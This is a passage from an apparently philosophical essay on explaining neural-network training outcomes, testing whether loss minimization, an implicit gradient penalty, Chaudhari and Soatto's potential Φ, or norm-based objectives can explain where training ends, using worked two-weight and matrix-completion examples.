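The output doesn't depend on the learning rate or the starting point, but it still matches the correct output when that changes. The fact that an output of 1 minimizes the loss therefore explains why the network outputs 1, as long as training continues for more than a few steps. The sharpness changes in every row. In Orzack and Sober's terms, the loss is an important cause of the sharpness, because changing the correct output changes the sharpness, but the loss is not a sufficient explanation of it.

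The row for stopping after two steps shows that a verdict holds only for a stated range of conditions. The output passes if the shortest run in the range has, say, 20 steps, and fails if it has two. Potochnik's criterion covers combinations of changes because changes that are harmless one at a time can be harmful together. For example, the output reaches 1 from starting weights of (4, 1) with a learning rate of 0.1, and from (2, 0) with a learning rate of 0.5, but from (4, 1) with a learning rate of 0.5 the weights grow without limit.

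The test applies to individual features of a network, not to the network as a whole. In the small transformers that lost their in-context learning, for example, the answers on the training data pass the test but the mechanism does not.

The main practical objection is that the largest pretraining runs are too expensive to repeat with several learning rates and random starts just to check an explanation. Researchers can run the test on small models, but they have to assume that factors that are harmless in small models are also harmless in large ones. That assumption is safer for the output on a common phrase, which the data determine, than for features such as sharpness, which the learning rate influences directly.

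### Replacing the loss with another objective

If training does not minimize the loss, it may still minimize something else. Some such objective always exists. Whatever weights w_end a run finishes with, they minimize ‖w − w_end‖², the squared distance to themselves. This is true of every network, including an untrained one, so it explains nothing. A substitute objective has to meet three conditions before its optimum can explain where a run ended:

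1. Someone can write it down before the run.
2. It does not depend on the path the run takes.
3. The run reaches its optimum.

The first condition rules out objectives built to fit the result. The objective can include the learning rate and batch size, since developers know them in advance.

Without the second condition, the path would explain the outcome. Whether the condition holds is partly a matter of degree, because an objective can have several optima and the starting point can determine which of them a run reaches. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* develops Sober's distinction between global equilibria, which a system reaches from practically any starting point, and local equilibria, which it reaches only from some. The smaller the range of suitable starting points, the more information about them the explanation has to include. In the extreme case it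 has to include the actual starting point, and there is then little sense in which the outcome would have come about anyway.

The third condition is the same as the coffee-cup requirement, and both nearness and harmless idealization apply to it. A run only needs to be close enough to the new optimum that the remaining distance does not affect the feature in question.

### A penalty on the gradient

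Barrett and Dherin (2021), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived a substitute objective from the size of the steps. Gradient descent with a small learning rate η follows, more closely than it follows gradient flow on the loss itself, gradient flow on

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

The second term penalizes steep places, so finite steps mildly bias training toward gentle slopes. Xu and colleagues' work on gradient fluctuation started from the minibatch version of this result. The objective meets the first condition because it contains only the loss and the learning rate.

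On the two-weight loss, the squared gradient is (xy − 1)²(x² + y²), so the modified objective is

½(xy − 1)² × (1 + ½η(x² + y²)).

Under gradient flow on this objective, x² − y² shrinks by a factor of about 1 − η²(xy − 1)² in the time of one step. Real gradient descent multiplies it by exactly this factor, so the penalty accounts for the drift toward flatter minima when steps are small. The final sharpness from (2, 0) shows how far this goes:

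| Learning rate | Gradient flow on the loss | Gradient flow with the penalty | Real gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.47 | 4.44 | 4.42 |
| 0.5 | 4.47 | 4.36 | 2.61 |

The penalty accounts for about two thirds of the effect of finite steps at the smaller rate, but only about 6% at the larger rate.

A parabola with curvature S shows why. Each gradient descent step multiplies the displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηS, while flow on the modified objective multiplies it by e^(−ηS − ½η²S²) in the same time. At ηS = 0.1 the two factors are nearly equal, at 0.9 and 0.9003. At ηS = 2, the stability limit, they are −1 and 0.018. Flow on the modified objective would take the weights almost straight to the bottom, but the real weights jump from side to side and get no closer. A smooth flow downhill cannot reproduce these jumps, so the derivation fails at the edge of stability.

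The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every minimum on the curve xy = 1 also minimizes the modified objective. At small learning rates, the penalty bends the path slightly toward the flatter end of the curve, but which minimum the run reaches still depends mostly on where it began. The modified objective therefore helps explain the path but does not provide an equilibrium explanation of the endpoint.

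### Paths that form closed loops

Chaudhari and Soatto (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles for Deep Networks*, looked for the objective that training with minibatch noise minimizes. They describe the long-run distribution of the weights as proportional to e^(−Φ(w)/T), where T increases with the learning rate and decreases with the batch size. In this sense, training minimizes the average of Φ over this distribution, minus T times the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out the weights are.

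Φ is proportional to the loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Chaudhari and Soatto found that the noise in deep networks is very uneven and covered as few as 1% of the available directions. Their theory then implies that the weights tend to be where Φ is low, which need not be where the loss is low. It also implies that the most likely paths are closed loops, so the weights circulate even in the long run.

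Noise can produce such loops even on the simple loss ½x² + (3/2)y². Each component of the gradient depends on only one weight, and the gradient always points away from the single minimum at (0, 0). Suppose the noise is equally strong in x and y but tends to push both the same way, with a correlation of ½. After the distribution of weights settles, there is still a steady flow around the minimum along ellipses. A full circuit takes about 13 units of time, or 1,300 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Φ still has its minimum at (0, 0), but its valley is tilted relative to that of the loss.

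Φ does badly on the first condition as a substitute objective. In the two-weight example, it can be calculated from the curvatures and the noise. For a real network that calculation is infeasible, and the alternative is to train for long enough to observe the long-run distribution, then derive Φ from it. If that distribution is unique, Φ meets the second condition, because every run approaches it.

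Under the third condition, whether the optimum can explain a feature of the network depends on what needs explaining. Training that continues long enough reaches the optimal distribution, which is an invariant measure, but no single checkpoint is the optimum. Φ could help explain how often checkpoints have some feature, such as a large weight in a certain layer. It could not explain why the checkpoint that developers released has that feature, unless nearly all checkpoints do.

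### A bias that no norm describes

Many proposed substitutes are norms, which measure the overall size of a vector or matrix. These proposals hold that training finds the solution with the smallest norm among those that fit the data. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, constructed a case in which the norm grows during training instead of being minimized.

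The task is to fill in the missing entry of a two-by-two matrix. The top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry, w, is unknown. The usual norms are smallest when w is 0. The network represents the matrix as a product of several square matrices and is trained on the three known entries.

The argument uses the determinant, which is the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two. A matrix that fits all three known entries has determinant w × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, whatever w is. With very small steps and suitably balanced starting weights, the determinant of the network's matrix never changes sign. If it starts positive, the network can therefore get closer and closer to fitting the data but never fit it exactly.

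Suppose the bottom-right entry has come down to ε while the two known entries of 1 are nearly right. The determinant stays positive only if wε is greater than about 1, so w must be greater than about 1/ε. When ε is 0.1, the loss from this entry is 0.005 and w is at least about 10. When ε is 0.01, the loss is 0.00005 and w is at least about 100. As the loss goes to zero, w grows without limit, and so does every norm of the matrix, although a solution with a small norm exists. Norm minimization therefore cannot describe the bias of this training process.

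Razin and Cohen suggest that rank, the number of independent rows, may describe it better. With w = 10 and ε = 0.1, the rows are (10, 1) and (1, 0.1), and the second is a tenth of the first. The matrix is getting closer to rank 1. But rank does not fully meet the conditions either, because an exact solution has a determinant of −1 and hence rank 2. The run is therefore approaching something that no finite solution attains. The argument also does not apply when the determinant is negative at the start, which happens half the time for a symmetric random start.

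One counterexample refutes the claim that some norm always describes the bias of training, but a norm may still describe it in particular cases. The penalty that matches early stopping in least squares meets all three conditions if the weights start at zero and the developer chooses the stopping time in advance. The maximum-margin direction of a linear classifier meets the first two. Training approaches this direction very slowly, but the labels the classifier assigns to examples far from the boundary stop changing long before the direction does, so the run is close enough to the optimum to explain those labels.
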